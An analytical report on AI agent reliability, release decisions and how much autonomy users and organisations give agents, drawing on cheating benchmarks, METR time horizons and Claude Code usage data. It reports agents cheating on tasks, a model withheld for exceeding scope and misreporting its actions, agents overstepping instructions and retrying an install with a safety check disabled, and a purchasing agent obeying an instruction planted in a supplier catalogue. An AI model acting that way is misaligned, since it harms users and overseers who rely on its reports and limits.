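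The six-week delay may also postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated a median postponement of two to three days in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the company can presumably use some of the time to prepare a better training run. The estimate comes from a model and concerns capabilities, not product release dates, but it is a reason not to assume that a six-week pause at one stage delays every later stage by six weeks.

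The most abrupt interruption came on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A government that is willing to intervene can therefore keep models off the market, in this case for 19 days, even when the developer wants to sell them and faces pressure from rivals. But the case provides almost no evidence about reliability, because export controls govern who may obtain a technology, not how well it works.

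### Cheating among models on sale

If reliability generally decided release, the models on the market should all meet some minimum standard. Figures from the security startup Gray Swan suggest that any such standard is very low. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
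|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Google sells one model that cheated in about one run in 12 and another that cheated in five out of eight, so even a single developer does not seem to hold all its products to the same standard on this measure.

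The figures cover only cheating, which is one kind of unreliability, and 25 scenarios cannot represent everything that customers do with agents. A model that cheats in half of Gray Swan's runs may cheat much less in ordinary work. Customers may also use a cheap model for small jobs where cheating does little damage, in which case a lower standard for it could be reasonable. The comparison includes only models on sale, so it does not show how many worse ones developers withheld.

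Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with a common standard for release. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra while other developers were selling models that may have behaved worse, although Gray Swan's figures do not include GPT-6.1 Astra and so cannot show whether they did. Each developer appears to set its own standard, perhaps based on its earlier models, its customers and its concern about bad publicity. Customers therefore cannot treat a model's being on sale as evidence that it will keep to its instructions.

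### Models that stay inside the company

A company's staff may still use a model that it withholds from customers. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well, but had "an extremely high bar" for shipping them to users. A model that fails the test for release may therefore pass the test for internal use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes an internal test of this kind, an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start using it.

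The gap between the models developers use and those they sell may be growing. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on 24 November that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models internal.

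If the companies kept an unreliable model for internal use, unreliability would decide whether it was released but might have much less effect on how it was used. Fewer people would be directly exposed to its mistakes, but its users would be the developer's own researchers, who can give it more autonomy than a customer's agent would have. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

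Competition may also give developers a stronger reason to use a model internally than to release it. A model that speeds up research helps its developer keep up with rivals even if it is never sold, so a developer that withholds it gives up revenue but not this advantage. Amodei said that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. This modest limit delays one kind of internal use and gives the company time to observe the model.

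The table groups the 2026 decisions by the reason the developer or government gave and by what changed as a result.

| Case | Stated reason | Margin moved | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government forces Anthropic to withdraw two models, June | Export controls | Release, by government order | 19 days |
| OpenAI slows GPT-6 Astra, August | Possible critical cyber capabilities | Release date and some internal work | 27 days from announcement to release |
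| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Exceeding scope, acting without authorisation, misreporting actions | Release | 50 days until its successor came out |
| Anthropic cuts live internet access in internal evaluations, October | Unintended actions on real websites | Autonomy, inside the company only | From October, with no fixed length announced |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models, November | Filters against misuse need improvement | Release | Until the filters improve |
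| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model, November | Time to improve security and alignment | Neither directly | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic waits before using new frontier models for capabilities research, November | Experiment in slowing development | Internal use | 14 days for each model |

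## How reliable must a system be before it is worth leaving unsupervised?

Once a developer puts a system on sale, each customer chooses whether to do a task by hand, let the system do it and review the result, or let the system do it without review. The cheapest option depends on how often the system succeeds and how much its mistakes cost.

### Two thresholds

Suppose a company is thinking of using an agent to process supplier invoices. Let *p* be the agent's success rate and *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches. Reviewing an invoice costs *c* and catches a share *d* of the agent's errors. Processing an invoice by hand costs *h*, and for now we assume people make no mistakes.

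Manual work costs *h* per invoice. Without review, the agent costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, ignoring its running costs. With review, the company pays *c* for every invoice. If the agent has made a mistake, the reviewer catches it with probability *d* and redoes the invoice for *h*, or misses it and the company loses *L*. The average cost with review is therefore *c* + (1 − *p*)(*dh* + (1 − *d*)*L*).

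Reviewed use is cheaper than manual work above the use threshold:

*p* > 1 − (*h* − *c*) / ((1 − *d*)*L* + *dh*)

Unsupervised use is cheaper than reviewed use above the autonomy threshold:

*p* > 1 − *c* / (*d*(*L* − *h*))

In the second formula, skipping the review saves *c*, but every error the reviewer would have caught costs *L* instead of *h*.

Suppose reviewing an invoice costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, processing one manually costs $40, and an uncaught error costs $100. The use threshold is then 1 − 35/52, or about 0.33, and the autonomy threshold is 1 − 5/48, or about 0.90. An agent that gets half its invoices right is therefore worth using if somebody checks them. Making it more reliable saves money and, above about 0.90, lets the company stop checking, but the company would use the agent either way.

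If an uncaught error costs $10,000, both thresholds rise. The company shouldn't use the agent until its reliability exceeds about 0.983 (one failure in 58 invoices), and shouldn't stop reviewing its work until its reliability exceeds about 0.9994 (one failure in 1,600). An agent that is right 95% of the time is now worse than no agent, because each reviewed invoice costs about $107 on average, compared with $40 by hand. Reliability therefore decides only how much autonomy the agent gets when the stakes are low, but also decides whether the company uses it at all when they are high.

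With the same costs for review and manual work, the formulas also give the highest stakes that an agent is fit for:

| Success rate | Worth using with review if an error costs less than | Worth leaving unsupervised if an error costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1,590 | $103 |
| 99% | $17,340 | $665 |
| 99.9% | $174,840 | $6,290 |

Customers make these decisions, which affect the developer's release decision only indirectly. A developer selling a general-purpose model needs enough customers for whom the model's mistakes do little harm. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, a marketing firm may buy it while a hospital waits, so poor reliability delays the hospital's adoption but not the release. A product meant only for hospitals has no such customers, so poor reliability could keep it off the market.

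The same is true of products that nobody can usefully supervise, such as telephone agents. The customer can only choose between unsupervised use and manual work, so there is a single reliability threshold, 1 − *h*/*L*, which is 0.60 at the lower stakes and 0.996 at the higher ones. Reliability therefore decides both whether the product is used and whether it runs autonomously.

### What moves the thresholds

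Assuming that people make no mistakes raises the use threshold considerably when the stakes are high. If manual work goes wrong 1% of the time, with the same $10,000 loss, the use threshold falls from 98.3% to 93.6%, while the autonomy threshold hardly changes. A company that compares its agent with a perfect employee will therefore reject agents that would have saved it money, but the comparison has little effect on when it should stop reviewing the agent's work.

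Better review has a similar effect. If reviewers catch 95% of errors instead of 80%, the use threshold at the higher stakes falls to 93.5%, while the autonomy threshold rises slightly. Cheaper review also makes supervised use more attractive relative to unsupervised use. At the lower stakes, cutting the cost of a review from $5 to $1 raises the autonomy threshold from about 90% to 98%.

The customer's calculation also leaves out harm to others. Suppose an error costs the customer $100 and its suppliers another $1,000. The customer will stop reviewing the system's work at about 90% reliability, but given everyone's losses, it should wait until 99.4%. It supervises too little for the same reason that a developer releases a system too early.

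### Errors over many steps

A long job gives an agent more chances to fail. If an agent succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and any failed step ruins the job, it finishes a 10-step job about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰) and a 100-step job about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If a failure costs $100, the agent's reliability on the shorter job is just above the autonomy threshold, and the longer job is only just worth giving to it with review. To work unsupervised on a 100-step job where a failure costs $10,000, the agent would have to fail at no more than about six steps in a million. This is one reason for organisations to limit how many steps an agent takes between checks.

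The calculation assumes that no mistake can be repaired, but agents often notice that a test has failed and try something else. If an agent with a 99% success rate per step repairs nine of every ten mistakes, its effective rate is 99.9% and it finishes the 100-step job about 90% of the time. Recovery appears to matter in practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced its measure of task length in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The paper attributes the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

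The calculation also assumes that steps are independent, so the chance of failing at one doesn't depend on what happened at the others. If instead 99 jobs in 100 were easy enough for the agent to complete every step, and it failed at every step of the remaining job, its average success rate per step would still be 99%, but it would finish 99% of jobs of any length.

Some evidence suggests that failures do cluster in this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance of success on every attempt, far fewer tasks would have had the same result each time. "Always" slightly overstates the consistency, because METR normally makes six attempts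 at a task, and an agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would pass all six about half the time.

Clustering makes long jobs more likely to succeed than simple multiplication suggests, but the customer gains nothing by retrying a task that the agent always fails. Having a second copy of the agent check the first may not help much either, if both have the same blind spot.

### How long a task can an agent do?

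METR's time horizons measure how an agent's reliability varies with the length of a task. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's success rate from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. It measures task difficulty in human hours, not how long the agent can run, since agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

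Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the best public models now have a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. But a 50% success rate is below the autonomy threshold in both invoice examples, so the horizons at higher success rates matter more for unsupervised work.

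A model's time horizon is much shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. When METR published its results for GPT-5, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the model's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%. METR has found that the two horizons grow at very similar rates, so the ratio between them is probably similar for newer models. If so, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have one of about five hours at 80%.

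METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 30 seconds. That estimate is too speculative to rely on, but it suggests how fast the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

If the costs in the $100 example all grow in proportion to the length of the task, the two thresholds stay the same and can be combined with the curve. GPT-5 would then have been worth using with review on software tasks of up to about five and a half hours, but worth leaving unsupervised only on tasks of less than about ten minutes. Its two-hour horizon alone is not enough to work out either figure.

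The horizons are uncertain, particularly the long ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason for the uncertainty is that METR (2026) had, as of January, measured how long people take on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in these human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The rate of improvement is therefore better established than any model's horizon.

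The shape of the curve is also in doubt. METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time a human needs to complete it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose roughly as METR assumes. A company that gives an agent three-minute jobs instead of half-hour ones may therefore gain less reliability than METR's curve implies.

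### Benchmarks and ordinary work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, but much paid work has neither. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on its own researchers' work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate at which OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

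By the thresholds for a $100 loss, the agents went in seven months from not being worth using on either group of tasks to being worth using with review on both. They were still far below the 90% needed to work unsupervised. OpenAI's real costs are certainly different. A researcher can also often fix a failed attempt instead of starting again, which would make the agents worth using at lower success rates. But the example shows that a large improvement in reliability can greatly change how agents are used without justifying an end to review.

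Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same OpenAI data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work. He compares estimates of the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models. Naam also compares OpenAI's figure with a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models, which is 133 times as long. That ratio implies that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

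The size of this gap depends on how Naam converts one kind of score into another, and some tasks that researchers set may be impossible for anybody, an objection Naam addresses. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. A model that falls short of that standard can still be well worth using with review.

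Work that depends on judgement is hard for agents to do and hard for people to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at this too, and METR rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But a reviewer has to think through most of the problem again, so checking a design takes nearly as much effort as producing it.

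If review is expensive enough, reviewed use is never the cheapest option. For it to be cheapest at some success rate, *c* must be less than *dh*(1 − *h*/*L*), which is $19.20 in the $100 example. If a review costs $20, the company should do everything by hand until the agent succeeds 60% of the time and then leave it unsupervised. A small improvement in reliability near that threshold would therefore take the agent from not being used to working unsupervised.

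### When the worker decides whether to check

An employee often decides how carefully to check an agent's work, while the employer bears most of the loss from mistakes. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who chooses what share of tasks to give to an AI system and how much effort to spend checking its answers. The worker gains from successes, loses from failures and dislikes effort. The employer gains or loses more than the worker from each success or failure, but bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

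The worker in this model does everything by hand, delegates everything and checks it, or delegates everything unchecked. Splitting the work is never better, because at any given level of checking, each delegated task changes the worker's payoff by the same amount. If a tiny improvement in the AI raises that amount from just below zero to just above it, the worker switches from delegating nothing to delegating everything. The change is gradual if each extra task is harder to hand over than the last.

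Under the paper's default values, better AI can make the employer worse off. In one example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time, and a worker who is quick at the job succeeds 75% of the time but cannot spot any AI errors. The worker's payoff is 3.5 from manual work and 3.1 from delegating, so the worker keeps doing the job manually, which is worth 7.2 to the employer.

Now the AI improves to 70%. Delegating is worth 3.8 to the worker, who hands over everything. The success rate falls from 75% to 70%, because the AI is still worse than the worker, and the value to the employer drops to 6.2. That is below the 6.4 the employer requires, so a worker who used to be good enough no longer is. The worker switches once the AI reaches about 68%, but the employer loses from the switch until the AI reaches about 74%, even though the worker is acting sensibly.

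A worker who is good at checking has the opposite effect. With the same 70% AI, a worker who scores 2 on the model's scale of checking ability would choose to catch about 70% of its errors. The success rate would rise to 86%, and the value to the employer to 10.1. But too small an improvement in checking can backfire by persuading someone to start delegating while their checks still miss too many errors.

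Huang and colleagues find that when the employer can observe checking, rewarding workers for it makes them check more and shrinks the range in which AI lowers quality. The employer could also require review. The model assumes that the employer can't see how each worker does the job, which is less plausible where software records every approval.

Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. AI help cut the clinician's time per case by about a third. The share of cases in which the clinician identified every condition correctly fell from 45% (17 cases) to 39% (15 cases), and the AI alone reached 37%. Under the fitted model, the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. This fits the theory, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and they offer the example as an illustration, not a test.

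### Not knowing where a system fails

So far *p* has been a single number that the customer knows. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) studies what happens when users know a system's average quality but cannot tell which tasks it will get wrong. His main illustration is a bridge whose supports represent the system's knowledge. Half the gaps between supports are 2 metres long and safe, and half are 8 metres long and dangerous, so the average gap is 5 metres.

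Someone crossing the bridge spends only a fifth of the distance over short gaps and four-fifths over long ones, so the average gap beneath them is 6.8 metres. A walker who will accept an average of no more than 6 metres is therefore right to stay off the bridge, even though the published average of 5 metres makes it look safe. In the full model, where the supports are scattered at random, the gap a user experiences is on average twice the simple average.

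Doubling the number of supports cuts the gaps to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends four-fifths of the crossing over the longer ones. Similarly, a better system fails less often, but its failures may be no easier to predict. A walker who can see the supports can use the short gaps and avoid the long ones, so even a bridge too dangerous to cross blind is of some use to them.

The invoice example shows how much it can be worth to know which tasks an agent will fail. Suppose an error costs $10,000. A company that knows only that its agent succeeds 90% of the time should do all 100 invoices by hand, for $4,000. If the agent always fails at the same 10 invoices and the company knows which they are, the company can do those by hand for $400 and leave the other 90 to the agent unsupervised, even though the agent's success rate is still 90%.

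OpenAI's agents are similarly uneven. They succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). A research team that knows this can give agents the monitoring and have people write the code, while a team that knows only the agents' average success rate across all its work might reasonably give them neither task.

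Users learn where a system works mostly by using it, which takes time, especially when tasks vary in many ways at once. Those who avoid the system because they don't know where it fails may never find out. A new version can fail on different tasks, which makes some of what users have learned out of date, so they may give it less autonomy than the old one even if its average success rate is higher.

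### When mistakes spread

In the two-threshold calculation, the company should review every invoice or none, because the invoices are all alike. The result changes if one unreviewed mistake can lead to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that reads a planted instruction in a supplier's catalogue. The agent then places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a person who misread the page might have placed one.

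In their model, *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *r* is the cost of reviewing one action, and *k* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action when mistakes don't spread. The average cost per action is *r*(1 − *a*) + *ka*(1 + β*a*), where β measures how strongly mistakes spread between unreviewed actions. If β is zero, the best choice is again to review every action or none. If β is positive and *k* is less than *r*, the best share to leave unreviewed is (*r* − *k*)/(2β*k*), up to a maximum of 1.

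If the review cost is $3, the harm is $1 and β is 1.5, the company should leave about 67% of actions unreviewed. The book prints 78%, which is correct when the harm is 30% of the review cost, rather than a third. If the harm rises to $2.40, the best share to leave unreviewed falls to about 8%. If the harm is $3 or more, the company should review everything.

Finding the exact share of actions to review matters less than avoiding the wrong extreme. With a harm of $1, reviewing everything costs $3 per action, reviewing nothing costs $2.50 and the best mixture costs $2.33. With a harm of $2.40, the best mixture costs only 2 or 3 cents less than reviewing everything, but reviewing nothing costs $6.

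When mistakes spread, the change at the autonomy threshold also becomes gradual instead of sudden. In the $100 invoice example with a β of 1.5, the company would start leaving some invoices unreviewed when the agent's success rate passed about 90%, and would stop reviewing altogether when the rate reached about 97%. As the rate rose between those two points, more errors would get through even though the agent made fewer of them.

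Chains of agents raise a similar problem, because each agent may slightly misinterpret the request passed on by the one before it. If 3% of the original intention is lost at each handover, about 14% is lost after five and 26% after ten. This calculation also assumes that the losses are independent, and one check against the original request could recover much of what was lost. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that at least one agent in a chain check its work against an independent source. They also note that nobody has yet measured the harm per unreviewed action, or how far mistakes spread, in a real deployment. An organisation that wanted to use this formula to set how much autonomy its AI systems get would first have to collect those figures itself.

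## Is autonomy in practice matched to reliability?

Few companies have the figures to calculate an autonomy threshold, so most rely on caution, product defaults and their experience with the agent. They can err by checking work that is nearly always right or by leaving an unreliable agent unsupervised.

Autonomy seems to be matched to reliability in only some cases. Organisations that build agents mostly keep them under tight control, but individual users of coding agents give up control as they gain experience, and the checks they keep may catch few dangerous actions.

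### How organisations use agents they don't fully trust

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed 306 people who build them. Their main analysis covers the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or in pilots. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top development priority for 38% of respondents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Reliability was therefore the main unsolved problem in systems that people were already using.

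The teams coped mainly by restricting what the agents could do. In 16 of the 20 cases covered by interviews, they had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It does each task by itself but cannot choose a different sequence. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sealed-off environment with automatic tests on the agent's work.

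Other restrictions limited the damage from a mistake. One agent that investigated software faults could read its company's systems but not change them, so it wrote bug reports for engineers to act on. Another had only the access rights of the person using it. Teams also tended to release agents first to their own colleagues, who could spot errors and for whom errors mattered less. 52% of the surveyed agents mainly served employees. Agents for outside customers had particularly narrow workflows, and a person had to approve critical steps.

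Limits of this kind can work even for products that nobody can usefully supervise, such as the voice agents in two of the 20 cases. A company can limit which records a voice agent reads and which actions it takes. An agent too unreliable to handle every kind of request a caller might make could still be reliable enough to confirm appointments.

Pan and colleagues found that 68% of agents ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five. Research prototypes ran many more steps. Teams didn't automatically loosen these limits when a better model became available, because they had built their instructions and tests around how a particular model behaved. A newer model could break the workflow, so one team kept its old model running alongside the replacement.

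These findings are what we would expect if unreliability reduced an agent's autonomy but didn't prevent its use, but the study can't test that claim because it includes only agents that organisations chose to deploy. Suppose 100 companies try an agent, 40 find it too unreliable to use, and 60 deploy it with tight limits on its autonomy. A survey of deployed agents would cover only the 60, so it would miss every company that rejected the agent as unreliable.

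The sample has other weaknesses. Pan and colleagues found respondents largely through professional networks and through events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Six of the 20 interviewed cases were pilots. Only 60 people answered the question about steps, so even in a random sample the margin of error on the 68% would be about 12 percentage points. The figures describe 2025, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

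### Are the limits too tight?

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, argue that a ten-step limit reflects what agents can reliably do, rather than a habit left over from weaker models. They gave models 150 customer-service tasks at a simulated online retailer of computer parts, with no cap on the number of actions and no human help. In December 2025 the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks.

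The stronger models mostly used the retailer's software correctly but missed things a human employee would have noticed. In one task, GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". It retrieved a message from a parent who had learned of a child's purchase when the package arrived and wanted a refund. GPT-5 didn't flag the ticket, although a customer who wants a refund for something already delivered is asking to return it.

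An agent that completes only six tasks in ten is far below the autonomy threshold of about 90% in the $100 invoice example, so the teams in the 2025 study had good reason to keep a person involved. But the models are now a year old, and Ritchie and colleagues didn't test whether a pause every ten steps would have prevented the failures. The interviewed teams also gave reasons other than reliability for their limits, including the time that long runs take.

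Google's experience suggests that people still supervise AI coding closely, even as AI writes more of the code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generated 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and later 75%, and that human developers reviewed all of the AI-generated code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute.

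These figures measure different things. If an engineer tells an agent what to build and corrects its plan, a person has steered the change even if AI wrote every line. AI's share of the code can therefore triple without much increase in its autonomy. The 88% also doesn't show how many of those changes would have gone wrong without a person. Still, Google DeepMind knows its own models better than any customer does, and it let them work alone on only about one change in eight.

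### What individual users allow

Individual programmers are freer to experiment than a company with customers to protect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives unusually detailed data on what they do. It combines records of Claude Code sessions with a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models.

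People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but interrupting works as a safeguard only if the user is watching and the action is slow or reversible. Nobody can interrupt a command that deletes a database in under a second. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with preventing harm. The most common reason,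 at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The rise in automatic approval may not all come from growing trust either. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to find the setting they wanted. The analysis covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day or more. These heavy users may have been more comfortable with automation from the start, and people who had a bad experience with the agent may have stopped using it.

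A better test of whether autonomy matches reliability is whether people supervise more when an agent is more likely to fail. In the sample of tool calls, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Agents are less reliable on long, difficult jobs, so people seem to supervise less when failure is more likely. But approving every step of a job with thousands of steps would take far longer than approving one edit, and a person may still check the finished work.

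Users do seem to consider the stakes. Anthropic had Claude rate actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and few groups of actions scored high on both. Retrieving patients' medical records, for example, scored 4.4 for risk, among the highest, and only 3.2 for autonomy. Just 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. But these ratings depend heavily on Claude's judgement. Cryptocurrency trading by agents scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, which seems low for something that can lose a lot of money. Anthropic couldn't tell, though, whether the trades were real.

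### Could the models handle more?

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of the evidence is that the longest turns grew longer between late September 2025 and early January 2026. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly instead of jumping each time Anthropic released a new model. If the models' ability had limited turn length, each better model should have produced a jump, so something else must have limited it, such as users' trust or the difficulty of the tasks they chose.

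Several other explanations fit the same line:

- Users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, so a sudden improvement in the model would produce a gradual rise in use.
- Improvements to the Claude Code software between model releases may have made longer turns possible.
- The mix of users and projects was changing. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling and people were returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.
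- A long turn isn't necessarily a successful one, since an agent that is stuck also takes a long time.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. Some turns may have been short because users gave the agent less autonomy than it could handle, but a turn can also be short because the task is small, such as renaming one function.

Anthropic also cites METR's estimate of a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that this isn't directly comparable with the length of a turn. GPT-5's horizon at the 90% autonomy threshold was about a fourteenth of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio held for Opus 4.5, it could, as a rough estimate, do about 20 minutes of human work at 90% reliability. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, the median turn corresponds to just under four minutes of human work, well within that limit, while a 45-minute turn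 corresponds to just under four hours, far beyond it.

On this estimate, ordinary use had room for more autonomy, but the longest turns, which were growing, did not. The estimate depends on an assumed speed and on a curve from another company's model. Also, a user who reviews the result of a 45-minute turn has still supervised it. Even so, the estimate means that growth in the longest turns is poor evidence that longer turns would be safe.

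Anthropic's data on its own staff are more persuasive. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Autonomy rose along with reliability, as it should. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and Anthropic's engineers probably know the agent's weaknesses better than most customers do.

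### What approval prompts catch

Users who keep approval prompts on may not be supervising much either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and in August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 proposed actions are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 97 and rejects three, but so does someone who picks the three at random. To tell the two apart, we need to know how often people approve dangerous actions.

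Agents do sometimes go beyond their instructions, and Anthropic gives several examples adapted from its own incident log. One agent, asked to "clean up old branches" (abandoned lines of work in a code repository), tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent, told to "cancel my job", picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. A third failed a safety check when it tried to install new software, so it tried again with the check turned off.

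Anthropic commissioned an experiment to see whether people notice dangerous commands when asked to approve them. The 1,053 participants, all paid professional testers, worked on coding tasks with Claude Code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share of such commands that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

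The testers were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. A programmer whose own database was at risk would presumably look more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that prompts work badly, because it wanted to replace them. But the fall from 17% to 5% is harder to explain by low stakes alone, since the stakes were just as low at the start. The fall fits the idea that people stop reading when nearly every prompt is harmless. Users may see many prompts, since Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

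People pay more attention to questions that come up less often and matter more to them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. Some of the plan rejections must reflect taste rather than errors. Even so, a person may provide more supervision by reading one plan than by clicking through 50 prompts.

A low catch rate greatly reduces the value of review. In the $100 invoice example, with an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors saves the company an average of $4.80 per invoice, almost the $5 that the review costs. A reviewer who catches 13.6% saves 82 cents. The company would do better to drop that review, even though the agent has become no more reliable. For coding agents, a permission prompt takes only a few seconds and the error it might prevent could cost far more than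 $100, but a low catch rate reduces the prompt's value in the same proportion.

Many Claude Code users have in effect stopped reviewing its actions before they run. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking permission for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows some of these commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command.

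The 25% of sessions that bypass checks are the clearest sign that agents are given more autonomy than their reliability justifies. Some of these sessions no doubt ran in isolated environments, as the Claude Code manual recommends, but probably not all of them did. Users who bypass checks on their own machines give the agent nearly complete freedom because they want to avoid interruptions, not because they have evidence that it is safe.

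### Replacing the person who checks

Anthropic responded with auto mode, an automated review. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview on 24 March. Anthropic made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July and began making it the default on 14 August. It is now the default on several plans.

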